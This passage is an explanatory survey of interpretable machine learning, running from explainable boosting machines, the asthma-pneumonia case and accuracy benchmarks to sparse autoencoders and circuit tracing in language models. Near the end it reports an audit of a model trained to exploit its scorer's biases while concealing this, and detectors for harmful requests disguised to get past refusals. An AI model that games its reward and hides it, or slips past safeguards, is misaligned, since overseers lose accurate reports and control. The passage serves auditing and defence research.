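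The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft researchers released in the software package *InterpretML* (2019). The first five steps below show how it learns the individual curves, as described in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021). It learns the pairs last.

1. Divide each feature's range into bins that hold about the same number of cases, and give every bin a score of zero.
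2. Using only the first feature, grow a very small tree to predict the residuals, the part of each outcome that the model does not yet account for.
3. Multiply the tree's predictions by a small number, such as 0.01, and add them to the scores of that feature's bins.
4. Recalculate the residuals and do the same with the second feature, then the third, and so on.
5. After the last feature, go back to the first, and repeat the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.
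6. Rank all pairs of features by how much each would reduce the remaining error. Keep the best few and fit a joint chart for each in a similar way.

The software keeps ten pairs by default, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that training runs for up to ten thousand iterations. The model stays readable despite having so many trees because each tree in the main cycle uses only one feature, so all the trees for age, for example, add up to a single chart.

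The small steps divide credit between features that overlap. Suppose two features are identical. If the first tree corrected the whole error at once, the first feature would get all the credit. With steps of 1 percent, a tree on the first feature corrects 1 percent of the error, a tree on the second corrects 1 percent of what is left, and after many rounds each feature has almost exactly half the credit.

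### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. A less accurate program learned if–then rules from the same kind of data, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

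AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that doctors, when researchers asked them about the rule, said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made the risk low. A low test error could not reveal this danger, because the patients in the test set had received the same care.

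The project decided not to use the neural networks on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the researchers knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single coefficient that they could change.

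Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model of the kind described above. They trained it on records from a set of 14,199 patients. The model has 56 charts, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features, and it was slightly more accurate than a random forest. Its scores are on the same scale as a logistic regression's. The starting score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27 and being 86 adds 0.35. If a patient's other scores cancel out, the predicted risk of death is about 8 percent at age 40 and 14 percent at 86.

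The asthma chart again showed a lower risk. So did the charts for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the cause was the same, that these patients may get earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can easily set such a chart to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but it is harder to decide by how much, because the data contain little evidence about asthmatics who did not get intensive care. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not work as well as editing the chart, since a related feature such as wheezing could pick up part of the pattern.

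An analyst could also have found the asthma pattern in a neural network by switching that one input on and off. But the 56 charts are the whole model, so doctors can look through all of them without knowing in advance what to look for. They still have to recognise a problem. The asthma chart stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. They could easily miss a pattern with an equally misleading cause if it matched their expectations.

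The asthma chart was also an accurate description of the data. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. Using it to decide who gets that care is dangerous. A readable model's chart can therefore describe the data accurately without showing how a disease itself affects patients.

Other charts in the model are just as easy to misread. The heart rate chart is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, but the data contain no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the hospitals entered normal rates as zero. The flat line therefore doesn't show that those rates are equally safe. The age chart has a small jump at 67, which might reflect retirement or a change of insurance. Caruana and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether such details are real.

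### Where reading breaks down

Additive models share linear regression's problem with correlated features. If x₂ always equals x₁, the models −1 + 4x₁ + 3x₂ and −1 + 100x₁ − 93x₂ make identical predictions. The second has two steep charts that almost cancel out, and a reader would conclude that x₂ strongly lowers the outcome. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) discourages such cancellation by penalising correlation between the terms during training.

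Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, reply that this does not identify the right explanation. When two features are identical, the penalty makes the model arbitrarily use one and drop the other. They also simulated an outcome that depended directly on three features, one of which was mostly a function of a fourth. A model with the correct three features had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with the fourth feature, which had no direct effect, raised the error only to 0.539. They recommend giving experts several good models to compare.

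Pairs of features add another ambiguity. In the running formula, the coefficient of x₁ and the slope of its chart could be 2 or 4, depending on how much of the product the pair's chart contains. Software can settle this by requiring each pair's chart to average zero along every row and column, which gives a slope of 4 here. This rule makes the charts unique when the features are independent, but it is a convention that the reader needs to know about.

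Charts are also useful only if each column of the data means something by itself. A curve for age or blood pressure is informative, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel is not, because the same object can appear anywhere in a photograph. Readable models for images therefore need a different design.

A model can be too large to check in full even when its columns are meaningful. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and 4,456 charts, and looking at each chart for ten seconds would take more than 12 hours. They sorted the charts by how much they contributed to a particular patient's risk, and found that usually fewer than 100 mattered. A doctor can follow one prediction this way, but is unlikely to check the whole model for another pattern like the one for asthma.

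A model described by short rules can still be hard to read if there are too many of them. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) built a neural network that predicts from a weighted sum of learned features, and described those features with rules of two or three conditions. A decision about spam involved about three active features on average, which anyone could read, but a decision about the type of forest on a plot of land involved 115. The rules also describe only some of the cases that strongly activate each feature, so reading all of them would still not give an exact account of the network.

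An expert can shorten an additive model by removing charts that make no sense to them. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends training the most accurate model first and then letting an expert prune or extend it, even if this makes it less accurate.

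## What a readable model costs in accuracy on tabular data

According to Breiman's "Occam dilemma", the models people can read are not the ones that predict best. Rudin replies that for most tabular data with noise in the outcomes, very small models predict about as well as complicated black boxes. Rudin counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, including scorecards, sets of curves and optimised trees. A weak result from a linear model or a CART tree therefore doesn't refute the argument. A fair test compares the best readable model with the best model of any kind.

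### Why noise favours simple models

An outcome is noisy if cases with identical features can turn out differently. For example, two people of the same age and with the same criminal record may differ in whether the police arrest them again. In contrast, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin's argument is about noisy outcomes, and has three steps:

1. Noise makes a model's error vary more from sample to sample. A complicated model fits the accidents of its training data, so it does worse on new cases.
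2. The analyst sees the poor test results and switches to a simpler family of models. In that family, a larger fraction of the models have about the same error.
3. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so if many models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple.

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to argue that analysts can usually choose a model they can read without losing much accuracy. Breiman had drawn a different conclusion from it, that nobody should trust an explanation of the data based on a single regression.

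Noise in the outcomes can hide a difference in accuracy between models. Suppose a complicated classifier gets 2 percent of cases wrong and a simple one gets 10 percent wrong. If chance then reverses 40 percent of the outcomes, in a way that no feature can predict, the error rates become 40.4 and 42 percent, and the gap falls from 8 percentage points to 1.6. A test set of 1,000 cases could easily fail to detect a gap that small.

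With other measures of error, noise may leave the gap unchanged and only make it look small. The best model without a product term has an average squared error about 1.8 higher than that of the formula 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, however noisy the outcome is. Without noise, the model accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the outcome and the formula for 100 percent. If the noise has a variance of 100, they account for 24.7 and 26.0 percent.

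Rudin makes an exception for problems with little noise, such as vision and language, where enormous neural networks dominate.

### What the theorem assumes

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) worked out the mathematics behind the third step in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They define the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a family whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest, and the *Rashomon ratio* as the fraction of the family in that set.

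In their simplest case, Semenova and colleagues treat the simple models as a random sample of the complicated family. If 1 percent of the family is good, the chance that at least one of N simple models is good is about 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which reaches 99 percent when N is about 460. If only 0.1 percent is good, N has to be about 4,600. Even ten yes–no features allow millions of small trees, so these numbers are easy to reach. But real simple models are not a random sample, and the researchers call the example artificial.

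Their more realistic theorem has three conditions:

- *Smooth error*: if two models make similar predictions, their errors are similar too. The errors differ by at most K times the distance between the models.
- *Good approximation*: every good complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
- *A large Rashomon set*: the set has room for B models that are all more than 2δ apart.

The theorem then guarantees at least B different simple models in the Rashomon set. It also gives a limit, which holds with high probability, on the gap between their training and test errors.

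The result depends mainly on the second condition. If a simple model lies within δ of the best complicated one, the first condition limits its extra error to K × δ, even if hardly any other models are good. A large Rashomon set increases the number of simple models to choose from, but it can't make a family of simple models flexible enough for the problem. For example, no sum of separate curves for x₁ and x₂ can closely approximate a formula with a strong product term. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the learners and datasets people use in practice.

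They therefore suggest an indirect check, which is to run several standard learners and compare their scores. If all of them score about the same, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a readable model is probably worth the effort. In their experiments, datasets with large Rashomon sets showed this pattern and had accurate simple models. Inferring a large Rashomon set from similar scores is less reliable, because several flexible learners can score the same after finding a pattern that no simple model can express.

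### Manholes, rearrests and loans

Rudin came to this view through applied work. From 2007, Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem. According to Rudin, readability made the whole project more accurate.

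In the 2018 paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin compared COMPAS with three rules that an algorithm had learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reported that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a good argument against buying a secret formula, but weaker evidence that accuracy doesn't require complexity, since COMPAS is a black box mainly because its formula is secret. The 2025 article also cites studies of recidivism among its examples of scorecards that match black boxes in accuracy.

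Credit scoring provides a more direct comparison, since Hoadley's scorecard beat a neural network on the same data. Hoadley tried scorecards with 27 to 36 characteristics, and all did equally well on the test sample. Adding adjustments for interactions did not help. Breiman called this case an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm and cites two later studies of newer data from the same company, now called FICO, that also found no trade-off. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) tested models that add up short rules, curves and straight-line terms. These models beat other readable models and were competitive with the best models of any kind.

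These examples all involve predicting rare or unpredictable events from imperfect records, which is where Rudin's argument should be strongest. Finding out whether they are typical requires a wider set of data.

### Seven datasets with very different gaps

Elhadri and colleagues compared their readable neural network, XNNTab, with standard models on seven datasets. The scores below are macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives every class equal weight, so a model can't score well by ignoring rare classes. The last column shows the lead of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, over the better of the two readable models.

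| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.015 |
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.015 |
| Income above a threshold | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Forest type | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
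| Phases of a gesture | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

How much accuracy a readable model appears to lose depends largely on which one the analyst tries. On the car ratings, logistic regression scores 0.616 below XGBoost, while the tree scores only 0.042 below it. On credit risk, logistic regression beats both the tree and a random forest, which scores 0.657.

The forest data fit Rudin's account. XGBoost predicts the type of forest well from the features, so the outcome can't be very noisy, and the readable models do much worse. The gesture data are harder to reconcile with it. XGBoost scores only 0.638, which might suggest a lot of noise, but its lead is the largest in the table. An analyst can't tell from a low score alone whether the outcome is noisy or follows a complicated pattern that even the best model has only partly learned.

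The gesture data also show how the indirect check can fail. XGBoost and an ordinary neural network score within 0.006 of each other, but the readable models score far lower. On credit risk, the black boxes' scores differ by up to 0.059, yet logistic regression comes close to the best of them.

This table leaves out the readable models that Rudin recommends, such as additive models and optimised trees. Adding them might narrow several of the gaps. Elhadri and colleagues' own network scores 0.634 on gestures, which nearly closes that gap, but a reader has to follow an average of 32 learned features for each decision.

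### Larger comparisons

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the largest recent study of readable models, tested sixteen methods on 216 datasets in more than 700,000 training runs. It compared readable models only with one another, so it can't show whether they are less accurate than black boxes.

In the study, numerical outcomes were predicted best by explainable boosting machines (additive models built from many small trees) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear regression was among the worst, so Breiman's comparison between it and a black box overstated how much accuracy readable models lose on such problems. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods' scores overlapped so much that there was no stable ranking, apart from a slight lead for explainable boosting machines and poor results for one simple probability model. This overlap is roughly what Rudin's argument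 implies for noisy outcomes, though the study did not test whether noise was the cause.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model, one of them the explainable boosting machine, with seven commonly used learners, including black boxes. They tuned every method on twenty tabular datasets, over a total of 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability. This rules out the idea that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average, or much more accurate on some datasets.

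*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets, suggests that such an advantage exists. It rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins between the two is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000. The other ratings in this table are for versions that researchers tuned and then combined into a small ensemble.

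| Method | Elo rating | Expected wins against the explainable boosting machine | Average improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 83% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 80% | 8.3% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1446 | 71% | 9.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | – | 14.4% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 16% | – |

The last column shows how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average. If the best method's error were 100, the explainable boosting machine's would be roughly 117 and LightGBM's 109. Boosted trees therefore usually win, but by a moderate margin. A single tuned explainable boosting machine, which is easier to read than an ensemble of them, has a rating of 1236.

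The bottom row qualifies Breiman's A+ for random forests, because the ratings imply that a readable model now beats an untuned forest about five times out of six. Both readable models and black boxes have improved a great deal since 2001.

### Tabular foundation models

For decades, boosted trees were the standard choice for accurate predictions from tables. Over the past two years, tabular foundation models have overtaken them on the usual benchmarks. These are large neural networks like TabPFN, which need no further training to predict from a new table. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how researchers build one:

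1. A program invents a table. It draws a random network of causes, in which each variable is a random function of the variables before it, and reveals some of them as features and one as the outcome.
2. The neural network receives some rows with their outcomes, predicts the outcomes of the remaining rows, and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors.
3. This repeats with new tables. The first stage of training for TabAbax uses 32 million of them.
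4. A user then gives the finished network a real table with known outcomes, together with the new cases. The network predicts the new outcomes directly, and its weights stay the same.

The first TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows, version 2 about 10,000 and TabPFN-3 about a million, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). *TabPFN-3* (2026) says version 2 was the first model of this kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks.

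The lead has since grown. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its most accurate version beat RealMLP on 96 percent of TabArena's test splits. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 91 percent. In a November 2026 TabArena ranking described in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), two other foundation models, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, lead with ratings of 1998 and 1971. Ratings from different years are only roughly comparable because they depend on which methods are included. But RealMLP was already well ahead of the explainable boosting machine in 2025, and the new models beat RealMLP nearly every time.

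Foundation models have therefore reopened the accuracy gap on small and medium-sized tables. The possible improvement over the explainable boosting machine, previously 14.4 percent, must now be larger, since the best error on many of these datasets has fallen. The win rates don't show how much larger, because they count narrow and wide wins equally.

Foundation models may succeed partly because Rudin's first step applies less to them. An ordinary flexible model learns only from its training data, so it can easily fit noise. A foundation model was pretrained on millions of tables and may have learned which patterns are likely to be real. Noise still limits how well any model can predict, but it may no longer put complex models at as much of a disadvantage.

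These networks are also harder to read than a random forest. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and none of them describes the user's data. The network computes each prediction from the whole table, so there is no separate fitted model to inspect. Cheng and colleagues cite one encouraging study, which found that such networks, across different designs, all reach their answers through fairly simple comparisons of how similar cases are.

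The advantage is smaller in conditions that matter for many real decisions. Most benchmarks split a table at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. But a hospital may need predictions for patients at a new site, and a bank needs them for next year's borrowers. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, includes both kinds of problem. Prior Labs found that, on this benchmark, tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still predicted best on new groups, later periods and very large tables. For tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on new groups and later periods.

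Results on medical data are also mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports a score of 0.842 for TabPFN-3 and 0.828 for XGBoost on diabetes records, where higher is better. The difference is well within the margins of error. On two large collections of intensive-care records, XGBoost was clearly ahead, scoring 0.819 to TabPFN-3's 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other.

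### When a small gap matters

An average gap can be a poor guide to any particular problem. XGBoost's average lead in the table of seven datasets is 0.06, but the individual leads range from 0.015 to 0.190. An analyst who relied on the average would overestimate the gap on credit risk and greatly underestimate it on gestures. The only reliable way to measure the gap on a given dataset is to train both kinds of model on it. This has become easier because a foundation model can produce a strong black-box score on a small table within minutes, which the analyst can compare with a readable model's score.

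Even a small gap in accuracy can affect many people. Half a percentage point means five extra errors in a clinic that sees 1,000 patients, but 5,000 in a screening programme that sees a million. If each error delays someone's treatment, the programme would need a strong reason to accept a less accurate model. A company that ranks advertisements may have no such reason, since few people need to understand how it chose an advertisement.

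Rudin doubts that many of the small accuracy gaps in research papers are real. Researchers could produce them by preparing the data slightly differently for their own method, or by repeating an experiment until it gave the result they wanted. Public benchmarks with fixed rules reduce this problem, so the objection applies more strongly to the older literature than to the TabArena ratings.

Benchmarks also test models on a fixed table with a fixed outcome, so their scores don't include gains from improving the data or the choice of outcome. The manhole engineers improved both after reading a model, but such gains depend on having a reader with the right knowledge.

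### Measuring readability

Most studies of the trade-off between accuracy and readability measure only accuracy. They label a model readable because of its family, even though a decision tree with thousands of endpoints belongs to the same family as one with eight. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) calls readability "hard to define and even harder to quantify". Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, report that the trade-off seldom appears in practice, which some researchers blame on the failure to measure readability.

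*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses size as a stand-in for readability, but only within model families, since nobody knows how many coefficients are as hard to read as one tree. On the datasets studied, optimised trees had far fewer questions than ordinary ones and were only slightly less accurate, though they took longer to train. By contrast, adding squares and products of features to linear models made them more accurate but much longer. The paper also criticises Kruschel and colleagues' readability criteria for ranking decision trees low, which few readers would expect.

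Researchers have also combined a model's number of parameters with people's rankings of how easy different types of model are to understand. They found that, among readable models, those that were easier to understand tended to predict less well, but they found no such relationship among black boxes. This suggests that choosing a short scorecard over a large additive model may reduce accuracy, even where the additive model is as accurate as a black box.

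Even a short model is no use to a reader who doesn't know what its inputs mean, so Rossberg and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and the other about physical signs of smoking. The researchers took the ten features most useful for prediction and trained a model on the five that volunteers understood best. They compared it with a model trained on the five most useful features.

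They report that the models with easier features still classified well, and that their explanations looked easier to understand. The demonstration was small, and its volunteers were not the customers or patients who would receive the explanations. Nobody has yet tested whether those people understand them better.

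## Images and language, where networks dominate

Coefficients and effect curves don't help much with photographs, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and a small camera movement changes most of them without changing what the picture shows.

Text has the same problem. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the effect of a token depends heavily on its neighbours. Suppose a model that rates film reviews gives a score of 0 to an empty review, −1 to "not", −2 to "bad" and +1 to "not bad". The Shapley values for "not bad" are +1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". They correctly add up to +1, but a reader would conclude that "bad" makes no difference, although deleting it would change the score from +1 to −1.

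Rudin's case for simple models does not extend to images and language, so some researchers design networks in which certain parts have a meaning from the start. Others train an ordinary network and then try to work out what its parts do.

### Networks with built-in meaning

In 2019, Rudin and colleagues presented a *prototype network* called ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph by comparing pieces of it with pieces of training photographs. To identify a bird, it works like this:

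1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
2. For each species, the model has learned several prototypes. Each one is the description of a real patch from a training photograph, such as the head of a particular cardinal.
3. The model measures how close each prototype is to every patch of the new photograph and keeps the best match.
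4. It multiplies each match by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each species.

In its last step, ProtoPNet multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each species. If part of a photograph matches the prototype of a cardinal's head with a similarity of 4, and that prototype has a weight of 1.2, the match adds 4.8 points to the score for "cardinal". The user can look at the prototype and the matching part of the photograph. On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes.

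The comparison is harder to follow, because an ordinary network produces the descriptions in step 1. Two patches may have similar descriptions because of their colour, their texture or something no viewer would notice. The explanation "this looks like that" accurately shows which patches matched, but not why.

*Concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named concepts instead of example patches. One part of the network predicts concepts such as wing colour and beak shape from the image, and another predicts the species from those concepts alone. On the same kind of bird photographs, an ordinary network got 17.5 percent of the species wrong. The bottleneck version got 19.9 percent wrong when the researchers trained its two parts together and about 24 percent wrong when they trained them separately. On X-rays of arthritic knees, where the concepts included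 bone spurs, the bottleneck version was no less accurate than an ordinary network. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that concept and get a new prediction.

Training the two parts together improves accuracy, but partly by letting the concept scores carry information that their labels don't describe. The first part outputs a number for each concept, such as 0.91 for "red wing", and the network can use the difference between 0.91 and 0.93 to pass on information about the beak.

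Concept models also need people to list the concepts and label many training examples with them. That is feasible for images of birds or knees, but nobody can list every concept a model needs to continue arbitrary text. Researchers working on large language models have therefore concentrated on analyzing networks after training.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which dozens of layers update in turn. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. Researchers who tried to understand such models by finding out what each neuron responds to kept finding neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, recalls the most famous case, a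 neuron in an image network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. For example, a network could represent three concepts with two neurons by setting the neurons to (1, 0) for concept A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. If several concepts are present, it adds their values. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the neurons' values by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the results. A positive total means the concept is present.

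| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later layer gets the right answer in the first three rows and fails only when all three concepts occur together. Most concepts are rare. A text about Texas seldom also concerns knitting and tax law, so a network can represent many concepts this way and make few errors. But a person who studied unit 1 by itself would see it respond to all three concepts and find no single description that fits.

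### Separating the activity into features

If the concepts are directions in the network's activity, a second network may be able to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* takes the activity of one layer and tries to rebuild it from a much larger set of candidate concepts, which researchers call features. (These are quantities inside the network, unlike the input features in earlier sections.) It first computes how active each feature is, setting negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the layer's activity as a weighted sum:

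rebuilt activity = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here aⱼ is the activity of feature j, and dⱼ is its direction, with a length of 1. Training minimises

(squared difference between real and rebuilt activity) + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The second term is a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given token. In the example with two units, features pointing along the units themselves could rebuild concept B, but only with activities of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. A feature pointing in B's own direction needs an activity of only 1. The penalty therefore favours the directions the network uses for its concepts, provided the concepts are rare. Researchers then read the texts in which each feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

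The labels are guesses, and a list of active features does not show what the network does with them. A feature for Texas might determine the next word or have no effect on it.

### From features to circuits

A chain of features that together produce an answer is called a *circuit*. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a way of finding such chains in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the autoencoder with a *transcoder*, which reads the input to a block of neurons and predicts the block's output. Its features can therefore stand in for the neurons. The method has five steps:

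1. Train the transcoder to imitate all the blocks of neurons in the model, with a penalty on activity as before. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Record which features are active, and hold the attention steps fixed as they were on this prompt.
3. For each pair of features, multiply the activity of the earlier one by the strength of its connection to the later one. With everything else fixed, these contributions add up exactly to the later feature's input.
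4. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's imitation differs from the original.
5. Delete the features and connections with little influence on the output, and group the remaining features by meaning.

The result is a graph linking the words of the prompt to the next word. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of connections. Deleting the weak parts typically removes nine in ten features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections remain.

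Because the error terms guarantee that the graph gives the same output as the model on this prompt, matching outputs are not evidence that the graph is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to an approximation that matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. LIME's small models work the same way. To test whether the graph is faithful, researchers change the original model's activity and check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

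Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The model could have memorised the whole association or worked out the state first. The graph contained both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and a route through features for Texas.

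When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became less active, while features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the experiment could easily have failed. It shows that the model used an intermediate step, the state, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so attributing the answer to words in the prompt could not have revealed it.

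Researchers also found signs of planning with the same method. When asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the first word of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

### How much the graphs leave out

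Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in the successful cases, the published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the examples because the method had worked on them, so they show what can happen inside such a model but not how often. According to Anthropic, the tracing takes a few hours and captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts.

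One reason is that the imitation is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues completely replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, without error terms. The most likely next word matched the original model's for 50 percent of the prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which left out the easiest ones.

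Some error terms hide the whole explanation. Claude refused a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, but nearly everything active on the scrambled words was error, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

A more basic gap comes from holding attention fixed. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose option B because it had internally marked B as correct, but not how the model determined that 1945 was the right year.

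The features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Claude completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" covers only some of the situations where the model says the word. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features.

The graphs predict the effects of interventions moderately well. Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the real model. But the graph's predictions diverged further from the real model's responses with each layer, so short chains are easier to trust than long ones.

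Auditors would like to use such graphs to find out whether a model has a dangerous goal. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. They found features for those biases that were active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the topic. One of the biased behaviours was adding an unrequested verse to a poem, and suppressing the features cut the probability of this from about 48 to 12 percent. But Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for. They warn that on an unfamiliar model the method could easily miss the part that matters, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence of safety.

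Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since replicated and extended circuit tracing. The results are therefore unlikely to be specific to one company's models or software, though the graphs for other models have the same gaps.

### Sparse features against simpler methods

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers cannot check directly whether sparse features match them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried an indirect test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, their features should help with a practical task. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those where the user disguises the harm to get around the model's refusals.

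The competing method was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of all the numbers in one layer's activity, with weights learned from labelled examples, much like logistic regression. The researchers trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 examples and tested them on requests from other sources that were disguised in new ways.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the layer's activity | Nearly perfect, including on new disguises |
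| One sparse feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 sparse features | Good on similar requests, distinctly worse on new disguises |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activity | Significantly worse than on the real activity for new disguises |

The sparse features did not do better on new disguises. The researchers had expected them to, because a detector with only a few meaningful inputs has fewer accidental patterns to rely on. The last row suggests that the autoencoder was the cause, because it had discarded some of the information about harmful intent when it rebuilt the activity. Training it further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

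The team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority but did not abandon them. The autoencoders' features had been useful for finding flaws in the data. For example, the harmful and harmless training requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned to recognize the formatting instead of the harm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, found that simple methods without autoencoders could reveal such flaws about as well.

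These results undermine the idea that sparse features are the model's real building blocks, since a detector built from such blocks should have worked. The results do not show that the features are meaningless. A linear probe needs someone to name a concept and collect examples of it, so it cannot be used to find a concept that nobody thought of, and it does not show what the model does with a concept.

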